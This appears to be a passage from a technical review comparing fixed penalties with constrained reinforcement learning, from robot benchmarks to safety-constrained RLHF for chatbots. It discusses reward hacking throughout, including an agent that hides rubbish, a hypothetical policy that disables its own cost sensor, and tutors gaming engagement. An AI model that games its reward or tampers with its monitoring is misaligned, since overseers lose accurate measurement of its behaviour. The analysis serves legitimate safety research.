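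An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. With a limit of 0.25 per episode, the filter replaces both hack and compromise with safe. All three choices then earn 0.6, so the agent has no reason to learn to choose safe itself. If someone later removes the filter, the agent may start hacking. Oh and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same filter in place after training.

### When no policy can meet the limit

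A strict limit may be impossible to meet. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers agents that must, with certainty, keep damage below a set budget. It shows that each environment has a minimum budget, below which no policy is feasible. Finding that minimum is essentially the same problem as finding which policies are feasible.

A fixed penalty always selects some policy, which can be an advantage when no policy meets the limit. If the safe policy had a cost of 0.3 instead of 0, all three policies would exceed a budget of 0.25, and the constrained problem would have no solution. A penalty coefficient above 1.5 would still select the safe policy, the least harmful of the three. But the designer would not learn from this that the limit could not be met. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm reports "Infeasible" in this case, so someone can decide whether to raise the budget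 or abandon the task.

An agent that is already running can't wait for that decision, so it needs a fallback. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that removes unsafe lane changes from a car's options. If no safe option remains, adaptive cruise control takes over.

The existence of a feasible policy isn't enough to keep an agent within the limit during training, because in the first episodes the agent doesn't know how much each action counts toward the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) therefore assumes that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, and notes that in many applications doing nothing is such a policy. In others, doing nothing is dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

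In a random environment, eliminating risk may be impossible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines a state as p-irrecoverable if every policy has at least probability p of reaching an unsafe state from it. If the agent starts in such a state, no policy can satisfy a limit below p on the chance of failure.

Relaxing a constraint from certainty to a high probability may not make it achievable over an unlimited time. If every step carries a risk of 0.001 that no policy can avoid, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves more generally that, in the systems it studies, the probability of staying safe forever can be positive only if there is a set of safe states that the system,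 once inside, almost surely never leaves.

Where no such set exists, a realistic limit has to cover a finite period. If the risk is 0.001 per step, the chance of staying safe is at least 95 per cent for up to 51 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) uses a chance constraint for similar reasons, arguing that an agent in a very uncertain environment can't keep every state safe. Oh and colleagues instead assume that disturbances stay within known bounds. Their guarantee is absolute within those bounds, but it doesn't cover a gust of wind stronger than the designer allowed for.

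### When the measured cost is wrong

Every limit described so far applies to the cost signal, which may leave out the conduct that matters. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a flawed reward. One of Singha's examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for visible cleanliness and hides the rubbish instead of removing it. A limit on collisions would not stop this, because the robot can hide rubbish without hitting anything.

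The problem is worse if the agent can influence the measurement. Suppose a fourth policy, tamper, disables the cost sensor and then hacks. Its reward and true cost are both 1, but its measured cost is 0. It meets every limit in the table above and earns more than any other policy that does. It also scores 1 under every penalty coefficient, while safe scores 0.6 and hack scores 1 − α. If a sensor misses violations at random, it still registers some of them, so a larger coefficient or a smaller budget can compensate for the missed ones. Neither change helps against tamper, because its measured cost stays at 0.

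Masking the sensor's controls would rule out tamper without relying on measured cost, but only if the designer knew that the agent could reach those controls and how. With a second sensor outside the agent's reach, the measured cost of tamper would again be 1. That policy would then exceed a budget of 0.25, and it would rank below safe under any coefficient above 0.4.

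## Experiments in simulated control and tutoring

Most published comparisons of fixed penalties and constraints report one result that reflects both the formulation and how well training worked. Two rules help separate these effects. If training finds the best policy for a given penalty coefficient, no other policy scores higher under that coefficient. If training finds the best policy for every coefficient, raising the coefficient never raises the cost. A result that breaks either rule suggests that training failed, whatever the merits of the formulation.

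### Fixed penalties on simulated robots

Achiam and colleagues made an early comparison of CPO with fixed penalties in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe area smaller than the circle. They tried fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned a high reward but had very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit.

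They tested no coefficient between 1 and 5. Some value in that range might have met the limit with a good reward, or the robot might have switched abruptly from one extreme to the other, as the agent in the three-policy example does at 0.6. It is unclear why the coefficient of 5 failed. Earning nothing may have been the best policy with that penalty, or the robot may have learned to stay put because its clumsy early attempts were penalized before it could run well.

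Adjusting the multiplier also had drawbacks. On the same task, a primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose sharply. On simpler tasks, Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the return.

A year later, in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Chen Tessler and colleagues tried to keep the average torque, or turning force, of six simulated robots below 25 per cent to prolong the life of their motors. They compared fixed penalty coefficients with their own method, RCPO, which adjusts a multiplier. Each cell in the table gives the final torque and reward.

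| Robot | No penalty | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
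| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty coefficient that works for one robot can fail for another. Coefficients of 0.1 and 100 both worked well for the ant, but with 0.1 the half-cheetah earned no reward and the swimmer exceeded the limit. With a coefficient of 0.00001, every robot exceeded the limit.

In these figures, the coefficient of 0.1 failed to enforce the limit only on the swimmer and the humanoid, the two robots that had the lowest returns without a penalty. This does not fit Tessler and colleagues' explanation that robots with high returns need larger coefficients.

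Some of the results also break the rules above. The humanoid used more torque with a coefficient of 100 than with no penalty, and it earned nearly twice as much with a coefficient of 0.1 as with none. A robot trained on reward alone should earn at least as much as any other, so the unpenalised humanoid had clearly not found its best policy within the million steps allowed. (The penalty applied to discounted torque and the limit to a plain average, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.)

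RCPO finished below the 25 per cent limit on three robots and slightly above it on the other three. The walker trained without a penalty met the limit and earned a reward of 3,364, while the walker trained with RCPO slightly exceeded the limit and earned 592. RCPO therefore earned less than a fifth of the reward achievable within the limit.

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, ran a finer sweep on five of these robots, with eight coefficients from 0.00001 to 100. No single coefficient suited every task. Their results are harder to interpret because they combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm that selected policies for reward and ignored cost, so the penalised agent learned largely from the experience of unpenalised ones. With coefficients of 1 and above, violations on some robots fell at first and then rose again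 during training, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the conflict between the penalty and the reward-only selection. No method they tried, including their own constrained one, met the torque limit on the half-cheetah or the walker. On the ant, a fixed coefficient of 0.001 did about as well as the best constrained methods.

### Several requirements at once

Each limit adds a coefficient to search for, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a character in a video-game arena. The character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and have energy left 99 per cent of the time.

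The experiment used seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Testing every combination took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven runs met it, and many also performed well. When the lava requirement was added, only two of the 49 runs met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs met them all and performed well.

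Suitable weights may still exist. In the search over two weights, the good combinations were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, and a grid with seven values per weight could easily miss a region that small. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would reduce the work. But in a grid search, each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, so five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

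Their alternative lets the designer state how often each behaviour may occur, and gives each requirement its own adjustable multiplier. It handled each of five requirements when only that one was imposed. When they imposed all five together, the character met every requirement but failed the task entirely, because it had settled into a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a limit.

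They fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The character then learned to complete the task while meeting the requirements. It learned faster still when the multiplier for success could also raise the weight on the main reward. So a policy that completed the task and met the requirements did exist, but the plain constrained method had failed to learn it.

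The comparison with the grid search is not quite even, because the runs with five requirements lasted 10 million steps and the grid runs lasted 3 million. Still, the constrained method needed one well-chosen addition from the designer, whereas hundreds of grid search runs found no solution.

Roy and colleagues also tested an impossible constraint. For 7.5 million steps, they required the character never to touch the ground. The constraint's multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and the character did not recover when they replaced the constraint with a feasible one. Rescaling the weights on the reward and the constraints so that they always added up to 1 prevented the collapse.

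### How much room there is for error

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments, to find the largest value at which the agent kept at least 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. That value was 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and the half-cheetah, and 30 for a point robot and the ant. A coefficient of 10 would therefore have been tolerable in four of the environments but too high in DarkRoom.

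In other tasks, almost any penalty is enough. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a small world with lava and a battery that can run down. In one set of runs, a penalty weight of 0.01 on lava, the smallest tried, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum.

That result depended on how the algorithm processed the penalty. The training method compares each attempt with others in a group. In the runs just described, it subtracted the penalties from the reward before comparing attempts. When it instead compared attempts on the reward and each penalty separately, then combined the results, the agent reached its goal more often. When there was also a battery penalty, the agent trained this way visited the lava more often for lava weights up to 0.5. The same coefficients therefore produced different behaviour under two versions of one algorithm, though in theory they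 define the same objective.

A very large penalty can be worse than none. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a group of agents had to collect data and finish at set locations. On average, they took about 106 steps with a large penalty for failing, about 28 with no terminal penalty, and about 18 with a Lagrangian penalty. The large penalty was meant to make the agents finish properly, but it mostly stopped them from learning how. Each average covers 30 runs, with ten random seeds and three sets of training settings, so one unlucky run does not explain the gap.

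### Where constrained methods do worse

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, popularised the PPO-Lagrangian baseline. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable multiplier to PPO, a widely used training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Belouadah and colleagues cite the Safety Gym experiments as evidence that such simple methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO, even though CPO has stronger theoretical guarantees.

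In a 2026 comparison of twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, stating the cost limit as a constraint did not ensure that the trained agent kept to it. The limit was 25 on each task. PPO-Lagrangian finished over it on four of the nine, twice by less than 1. CPO exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, and on one of those three its cost was 33.3.

Penalty methods gave mixed results in the same tests. One uses a logarithmic barrier that in theory keeps the cost below the limit, but it finished above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Another, EPO, finished within the limit on eight tasks and at 25.2 on the ninth, usually with a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian. A separate neural network sets the strength of EPO's penalty during training, so the penalty is not fixed. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, but Belouadah and colleagues gave it different settings for running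 and navigation tasks.

A penalty with a constant weight can also beat constrained methods if it accounts for the cost limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) penalize the agent in proportion to its excess cost and give it a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little by being extremely cautious. On the ant and half-cheetah running tasks, two constrained methods earned more reward than theirs but struggled to find a policy that kept within the limit.

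Hazra and colleagues state that any weight at least as large as the optimal multiplier preserves the solution of the constrained problem, but their bonus can make the agent more cautious than the limit requires. In the three-policy example, the optimal multiplier is 0.6. With a weight of 1 and the bonus setting from their running tasks, the safe policy scores about 0.80 and the even mixture only 0.75, so the agent chooses the safe policy and uses none of the budget.

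The same algorithms rank differently on other benchmarks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both on difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CPO was safer on some of them, but often with negative rewards. In *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with eight environments, PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every cost limit at the second and third difficulty levels. A plain penalty, which subtracted cost from reward, produced a compromise between the two that was not guaranteed to meet the limit. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers operations research planning problems, CPO and two related methods gave the steadiest trade-offs between reward and violations, but no method was best on every problem.

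PPO-Lagrangian was the safest baseline in one benchmark and among the least reliable in another. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the amount of training, which ran to 500 million steps in *CRAX*. A designer can't conclude much from one benchmark's results about how a constrained method will perform on a new problem.

### The tutoring study

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi warn that "persistent reward hacking may remain optimal under the shaped objective". The warning is true for any coefficient up to the hacking threshold, but they also say their experiments illustrate it.

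The main experiment simulates a tutor that teaches 15 concepts over 100 steps. Its reward measures engagement, with a bonus for novelty and a deduction for difficulty. Learning enters only through three costs, which are separate from the reward and apply to insufficient progress, low cognitive demand and engagement without learning.

The constrained tutor has a budget and an adjustable multiplier for each cost. An action mask also stops it from presenting a concept until the pupil's estimated mastery of every prerequisite reaches 0.7. A pupil who hasn't learned enough algebra, for instance, would not see calculus. The shaped tutor trains on a single reward, which is engagement minus 0.5 times the cost for insufficient progress and minus 1.0 times the cost for engagement without learning. This reward omits the cost for low demand, so the two tutors are not trained on the same costs.

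Olukola and Rahimi trained each kind of tutor ten times. The shaped tutor ended up identical to an unpenalised one, to every printed digit.

| | Unpenalised and shaped tutors | Constrained tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement return | 34.64 | 32.73 |
| Cost: insufficient progress | 0.917 | 0.871 |
| Cost: low demand | 19.02 | 9.69 |
| Cost: engagement without learning | 27.14 | 23.14 |
| Score under the stated penalty | 7.04 | 9.15 |

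The last row is not in the paper but can be calculated from the others. The shaped tutor scores 34.64 − 0.5 × 0.917 − 27.14, or about 7.04. The constrained tutor scores 32.73 − 0.5 × 0.871 − 23.14, or about 9.15. The constrained tutor therefore does better on the penalized reward that the shaped tutor was trained on, so the hacking policy was not optimal under the penalty.

The stated weight of 1 was well above the threshold at which the constrained policy becomes preferable to the hacking policy. Switching from the hacking policy to the constrained one lowers the return by 1.91 and the cost for engagement without learning by 4.00, so a weight of about 0.47 on that cost would have been enough to make the switch worthwhile.

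This calculation assumes that the paper's returns and costs are on the same scale. If only one were discounted, and both were spread evenly over 100 steps, their scales would differ by a factor of about 0.63. The constrained tutor would still score higher in either case. The order would reverse only if the reported costs were more than about twice the amount the shaped reward subtracted.

A smaller test in the same study needs no such assumption. It has five steps and five concepts, each a prerequisite for the next. At each step the tutor can hack, for a reward of 1 and no learning, or teach the next concept, for a reward of 0.6 and an 80 per cent chance of success. Hacking incurs the cost for engagement without learning, so under the stated weights it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A failed lesson incurs both penalised costs, which come to 1.5, so teaching scores

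0.6 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3

on average. There is always another concept to teach, so the best policy under the penalty is to teach at every step and never hack. Its discounted score is about 1.47. The trained constrained tutor, which still hacked about 30 per cent of the time, scores about 0.40.

Olukola and Rahimi list the shaped tutor among the methods for their small tests but leave it out of the results tables for those tests. This is unfortunate because these are the only tests where one can work out the right answer by hand and check whether training found it.

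### A penalty or a bonus

If hacking was not optimal, something else must explain why the shaped tutor behaved exactly like the unpenalised one. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that shaping added only a small penalty relative to the engagement reward, and report that diagnostic checks confirmed the shaping was active. But at the stated weights, the penalty on the final policy is 27.6, about 80 per cent of its return. A penalty that large should have changed training at least slightly, even if the tutor never found a better policy. Ten runs that match to two decimal places suggest the shaping signal had no effect on the trained tutor.

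A possible reason appears in another passage, where Olukola and Rahimi describe a larger version with 25 concepts. There they write the shaping term as a weight times the pupil's gain in mastery at each step. This is a bonus for learning, whereas the earlier formula was a penalty for not learning. Both have the same purpose, but their sizes are very different. When a pupil learns nothing from an engaging step, the tutor loses a full unit under the penalty, but under the bonus it only misses a reward that would have been close to zero anyway.

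They raised the weight on this term from 0.05 to 5, and every shaped tutor again matched the unpenalised one. They attribute this to the tiny gains in mastery per step. That explanation is sensible for a bonus, but it does not support their broader conclusion that additive penalties may be ineffective in realistic tutoring, because a penalty on the costs they define would not be tiny.

On this second reading, the claim about optimality may be right. In one later experiment, the constrained tutor raised the mastery gained per episode from 0.796 to 1.226 but lowered return by 2.38. At a weight of 5, the extra mastery adds only 2.15 to the score, so the hacking policy still scores slightly higher than the constrained one. A weight above about 5.5 would reverse the order. This would be an ordinary case of a coefficient set too low, but it would not explain the identical digits, because a weight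 of 5 should have had some effect on training.

### Budgets and real data

For the 15-concept simulation, Olukola and Rahimi set each budget at 1.02 times the cost of the unpenalised tutor, so that tutor is already within every budget on average. It also earns more reward than the constrained tutor, which makes it the better solution to the constrained problem as the paper defines it. The constrained tutor did reduce the costs, which may well be what a teacher would want, but the budgets did not require it to. The reduction may have come from the mask or some other feature of training, and no run in the main results tests the mask without the multipliers.

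In the 25-concept version, the constrained tutor met all its budgets in eight of ten runs and narrowly exceeded the budget for low demand in the other two. None of the other tutors met all the budgets in any run.

Olukola and Rahimi then analysed records from two learning platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the one behind XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics dataset. In 26.5 per cent of the Junyi interactions and 3.1 per cent of those in XES3G5M, a pupil answered correctly but showed no gain in mastery. They describe this as reward hacking in deployed systems. The results do show that pupils can be engaged without a measured gain in learning, but a pupil who needs several correct answers to move up a level would produce the same pattern even with a good tutor.

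They used each dataset to work out which concepts depend on which, and trained new tutors in simulated lessons built on those dependencies. None of these tutors taught a real pupil. The constrained tutor again produced lower engagement and higher mastery than the others, with mastery gains of 18.3 per cent on Junyi and 54.0 per cent on XES3G5M.

The budgets were now 90 per cent of the unpenalised tutor's costs, and a run counted as successful if it exceeded them by no more than 10 per cent, so each cost had to be at most 99 per cent of the unpenalised tutor's. The constrained tutor met this limit for all three costs in 20 per cent of its runs on XES3G5M and in none on Junyi. On Junyi, its average cost for low demand did not fall, and its cost for insufficient progress rose from 0.674 to 0.707.

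Another oddity in the XES3G5M figures is that the unpenalised tutor's return, three costs and hacking-severity index all match those from the 15-concept simulation, to the precision reported for the simulation. The XES3G5M environment has 14 concepts and takes its prerequisites from real course material, so all five averages are very unlikely to match by chance. The paper does not comment on this. Unless the match can be explained, the XES3G5M results should not count as independent confirmation of the simulation.

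### Testing whether hacking is optimal

An experiment can test directly whether hacking is optimal under a fixed penalty, but it has to compare scores as well as behaviour. A researcher could train one agent with the penalty and another with a constraint, then calculate the penalised score of both. If the constrained agent scores higher, the penalised agent has failed to learn the better policy. If the penalised agent hacks and scores higher, hacking may be optimal, although some untried policy could still beat it. A stronger test would continue training the constrained agent under the fixed penalty and see whether it starts hacking.

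None of these studies reports such a test. The ant that incurred massive costs with a coefficient of 1 may well have found the best policy under that penalty, and the theory guarantees that such cases exist whenever the coefficient is small enough. But the support for optimal hacking comes from that theory. The experiments are much better evidence that suitable coefficients are hard to find and differ widely between tasks, and that training often misses the best policy even when the coefficient is adequate. The walker under RCPO and the game character with five requirements show that constrained training can also miss its optimum.

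## Fixed and adaptive penalties in language model training

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An episode usually has one step, in which the chatbot receives a prompt and responds.

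A helpful answer to a dangerous question can do harm, so developers have to choose between a penalty and a limit in language model training too. In the three-policy example, hack would be a chatbot that answers every request in full, safe would refuse anything doubtful, and compromise would answer some doubtful requests.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Raters ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Raters also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned from both these labels and the harmlessness rankings. A positive cost means that a response is harmful, and a negative cost means that it is harmless.

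Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses, and enforced that with an adjustable multiplier. Their rule changes the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + η × λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier therefore never reaches zero, but it changes slowly when it is small. With their later step size of 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 4 per cent per update, while a multiplier of 0.01 grows by only 0.04 per cent.

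Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human raters considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The multiplier may not have caused all of this drop, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also trained chatbots with seven fixed weights on cost. (They call this "reward shaping" and cite the work on potential-based terms, which is a different technique.) They used the language model GPT-4 to compare each chatbot's responses with those of the original model, Alpaca-7B, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 were too high, so training improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

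This is good evidence that the weight matters, but weaker evidence that it has to be adjustable. The comparison included no weights between 0.5 and 1, or between 2 and 5. It also measured how often GPT-4 preferred a response, not whether the average cost met the limit. If the adjustable method had achieved a higher modelled reward and a lower modelled cost without moving further from the original model, then the fixed-weight training would have failed to find the best policy for its own objective. GPT-4's preferences can't show whether this happened, because the chatbots were not trained on them.

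### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a fixed weight. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

J_r − ρ × max(0, J_c − d)

which is the exact penalty on average excess cost. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if ρ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large.

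Training may not find the best policy. Pandit and colleagues also chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using R_max, so they did not calculate ε for the chatbot they trained.

One experiment compared a fixed penalty weight of 30 with a weight that varied between 3 and 10. With the varying weight, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training, still had costs above the safety threshold. With the weight of 30, every tested response had a cost below the threshold, but many were much less helpful. The experiment changed both the size of the weight and whether it varied, so it doesn't show which change caused these differences.

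The loss of helpfulness is surprising, because raising the weight of an exact penalty beyond the necessary level should not change the best policy. Pandit and colleagues report that the high weight heavily penalised responses that were only just safe. This could happen if training applied the penalty to each response individually, or if noisy estimates kept triggering it.

The test result at a weight of 30 is not a guarantee, and the same cost model both guided the training and measured its success. In a separate test of CS-RLHF on 1,000 prompts, the cost model classified 898 responses as safe, but human experts considered 56 of those unsafe. A chatbot could therefore still give some harmful answers even if the cost model classified all its responses as safe.

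People preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF. On 1,172 prompts, they found its response more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455, and they also preferred it more often for helpfulness. But CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

The CS-RLHF paper criticises the earlier cost model for learning from both rankings and safety labels. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to rank but only k safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. In the paper's worked example with five responses, a response that is labelled safe but ranked as more harmful than another safe one gets a cost above zero. CS-RLHF's cost model therefore learns only from safety labels.

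### Averages over prompts

A chatbot can meet a limit on average cost while still giving harmful answers to a few prompts, and negative costs make this easier. Suppose it answers 99 cooking questions at a cost of −1 each and one question about poisons at a cost of 50. Its average cost is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero, because the negative costs of the harmless answers offset the cost of the harmful one. If three questions in a hundred are about poisons, the same chatbot has an average cost of 0.53 and exceeds the limit.

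Costs in CS-RLHF lie between 0 and 1, so harmless answers can't have negative costs, but they still lower the average. With a limit of 0.5 on the average cost, half of the answers could have the maximum cost if the other half had none.

A developer also has to estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this uncertainty. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a chatbot on the rest, under a stricter limit than the real one. It then measures the chatbot's costs on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence bound for the average:

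average + t × (standard deviation) / √m

Here m is the number of test responses, and t depends on the acceptable chance of error. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot.

For example, suppose the limit is zero, the measured average is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the acceptable chance of error is 10 per cent, so t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test responses, the bound is about −0.06 and the chatbot passes. With 400, the bound is about 0.03 and the same chatbot fails, because the smaller sample makes the estimate of the average less certain.

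Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 10 per cent chance of error, and none produced a chatbot over the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

The guarantee still covers only the average modelled cost, and it holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The zero point of this cost is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, and adding 5 to every response's cost would leave the rankings unchanged. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't show that a typical response is harmless. It was meant to show this in Safe RLHF, where the safety labels helped to set the zero point.

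The penalty can also apply to single responses. Pandit and colleagues generate ten candidate responses to each prompt and choose the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty weight is large enough, the chosen response's modelled cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This bound applies to each prompt separately, but the method gives no protection when all ten candidates are harmful or the cost model is wrong.

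### How normalisation changes a weight

The training algorithm can also change a weight's effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages each response.

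If the reward is r − αc, the advantage is

(σ_r/σ_S) z_r − α (σ_c/σ_S) z_c

where z_r and z_c are the reward and the cost after separate normalisation, σ_r and σ_c are their standard deviations, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives this formula and shows that the effective weights depend on how much rewards and costs vary within the group.

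Suppose half of a group chooses hack and half chooses safe. With α = 0.5, hack scores 0.5 and safe scores 0.6, which normalisation turns into −1 and +1. With α = 50, the scores are −49 and 0.6, which also become −1 and +1. Once the coefficient is above the threshold of 0.4, raising it further has no effect on this group.

Dividing by the standard deviation also helps explain why a weight of 0.01 was enough to keep the agent out of the lava in the paper's grid world. The agent earned a reward only for reaching its goal. In a group where every attempt reached the goal, or none did, the attempts differed only in their penalties. The division then cancelled the weight, so 0.01 had the same effect as 1.

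The paper recommends normalising the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. In the grid world, this made the number of lava visits change more gradually with the weight. But it also changes the exchange rate between reward and cost. In the group of hack and safe, the standard deviation is 0.2 for reward and 0.5 for cost. With α = 0.5, hack has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and safe has −0.5, so the algorithm encourages hacking. To prevent this, the coefficient must exceed 1, compared with 0.4 without normalisation. An adjustable multiplier can keep rising until the agent meets its budget, but a fixed coefficient calculated from the original rewards and costs may produce the wrong behaviour.

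The paper also tested the two kinds of normalisation on school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short responses, and the constraints covered correctness and format. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. GDPO is an earlier method that combines several rewards without stating any of them as constraints.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
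| GDPO | 127 | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined normalisation | 120 | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 257 | 88.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 89.1% |

With combined normalisation, the constrained method gave up even more correctness for brevity than GDPO did, so an adjustable multiplier alone was not enough to protect correctness.

Fixed weights did worse than constrained GRPO in a driving test of a model that processes images and text. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.651 out of 1 on realistic scenes. Four runs with fixed weights lowered the score to between 0.445 and 0.623, while the two constrained GRPO runs raised it to 0.743 and 0.774. However, the paper tried only two sets of fixed weights. Even the best constrained run kept the car within the drivable area in 92.8 per cent of cases, below the target of 99 per cent.

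### The penalty on divergence

RLHF usually includes another penalty, which discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the original model. The reward model learned from responses like the original model's and may be unreliable for very different ones. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x it is

D(π, π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

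where π₀ is the original model and the sum runs over all possible responses y. Training then maximises the average reward minus βD. This is a fixed cost penalty, with divergence as the cost and β as the penalty coefficient. A developer can instead set a limit on divergence, or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target.

Even when β is fixed, the weight on divergence relative to helpfulness can change. Safe RLHF uses β = 0.1, but it divides the reward and harm terms by 1 + λ and gives divergence a constant weight of β/2. The relative weight is therefore (1 + λ)β/2, which is 0.1 when the multiplier λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3.

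The divergence penalty also removes the ties that make a fixed weight on harm unreliable. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the fact that for each weight λ on cost there is only one best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β )

As λ rises, this policy's average cost falls smoothly instead of jumping from one corner of the frontier to the next. Suppose the original model chooses hack, compromise and safe equally often, and β is 0.1. Setting λ to about 0.654 then gives an average cost of exactly 0.25. The best policy at that weight chooses hack about 4 per cent of the time, compromise 41 per cent and safe 54 per cent. It earns 0.741, slightly less than the 0.75 of the even mixture.

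In this setting, a fixed weight can enforce a limit on the average, but the developer must find the right weight. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, calculates it from the limit. LARA samples responses from the original model to a small set of prompts, scores them with the reward and cost models, and searches for the weight at which the average cost given by the formula equals the limit. It then keeps this weight fixed and doesn't change the language model. For each new prompt, the model can generate several responses, and LARA selects the one with the highest r − λc.

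Choosing the best of several responses only approximates the formula, but it worked well in tests on two small language models. Weights below the calculated one broke the limit, and higher weights met it but reduced helpfulness. On one of the models, Safe RLHF gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, though it requires retraining the model.

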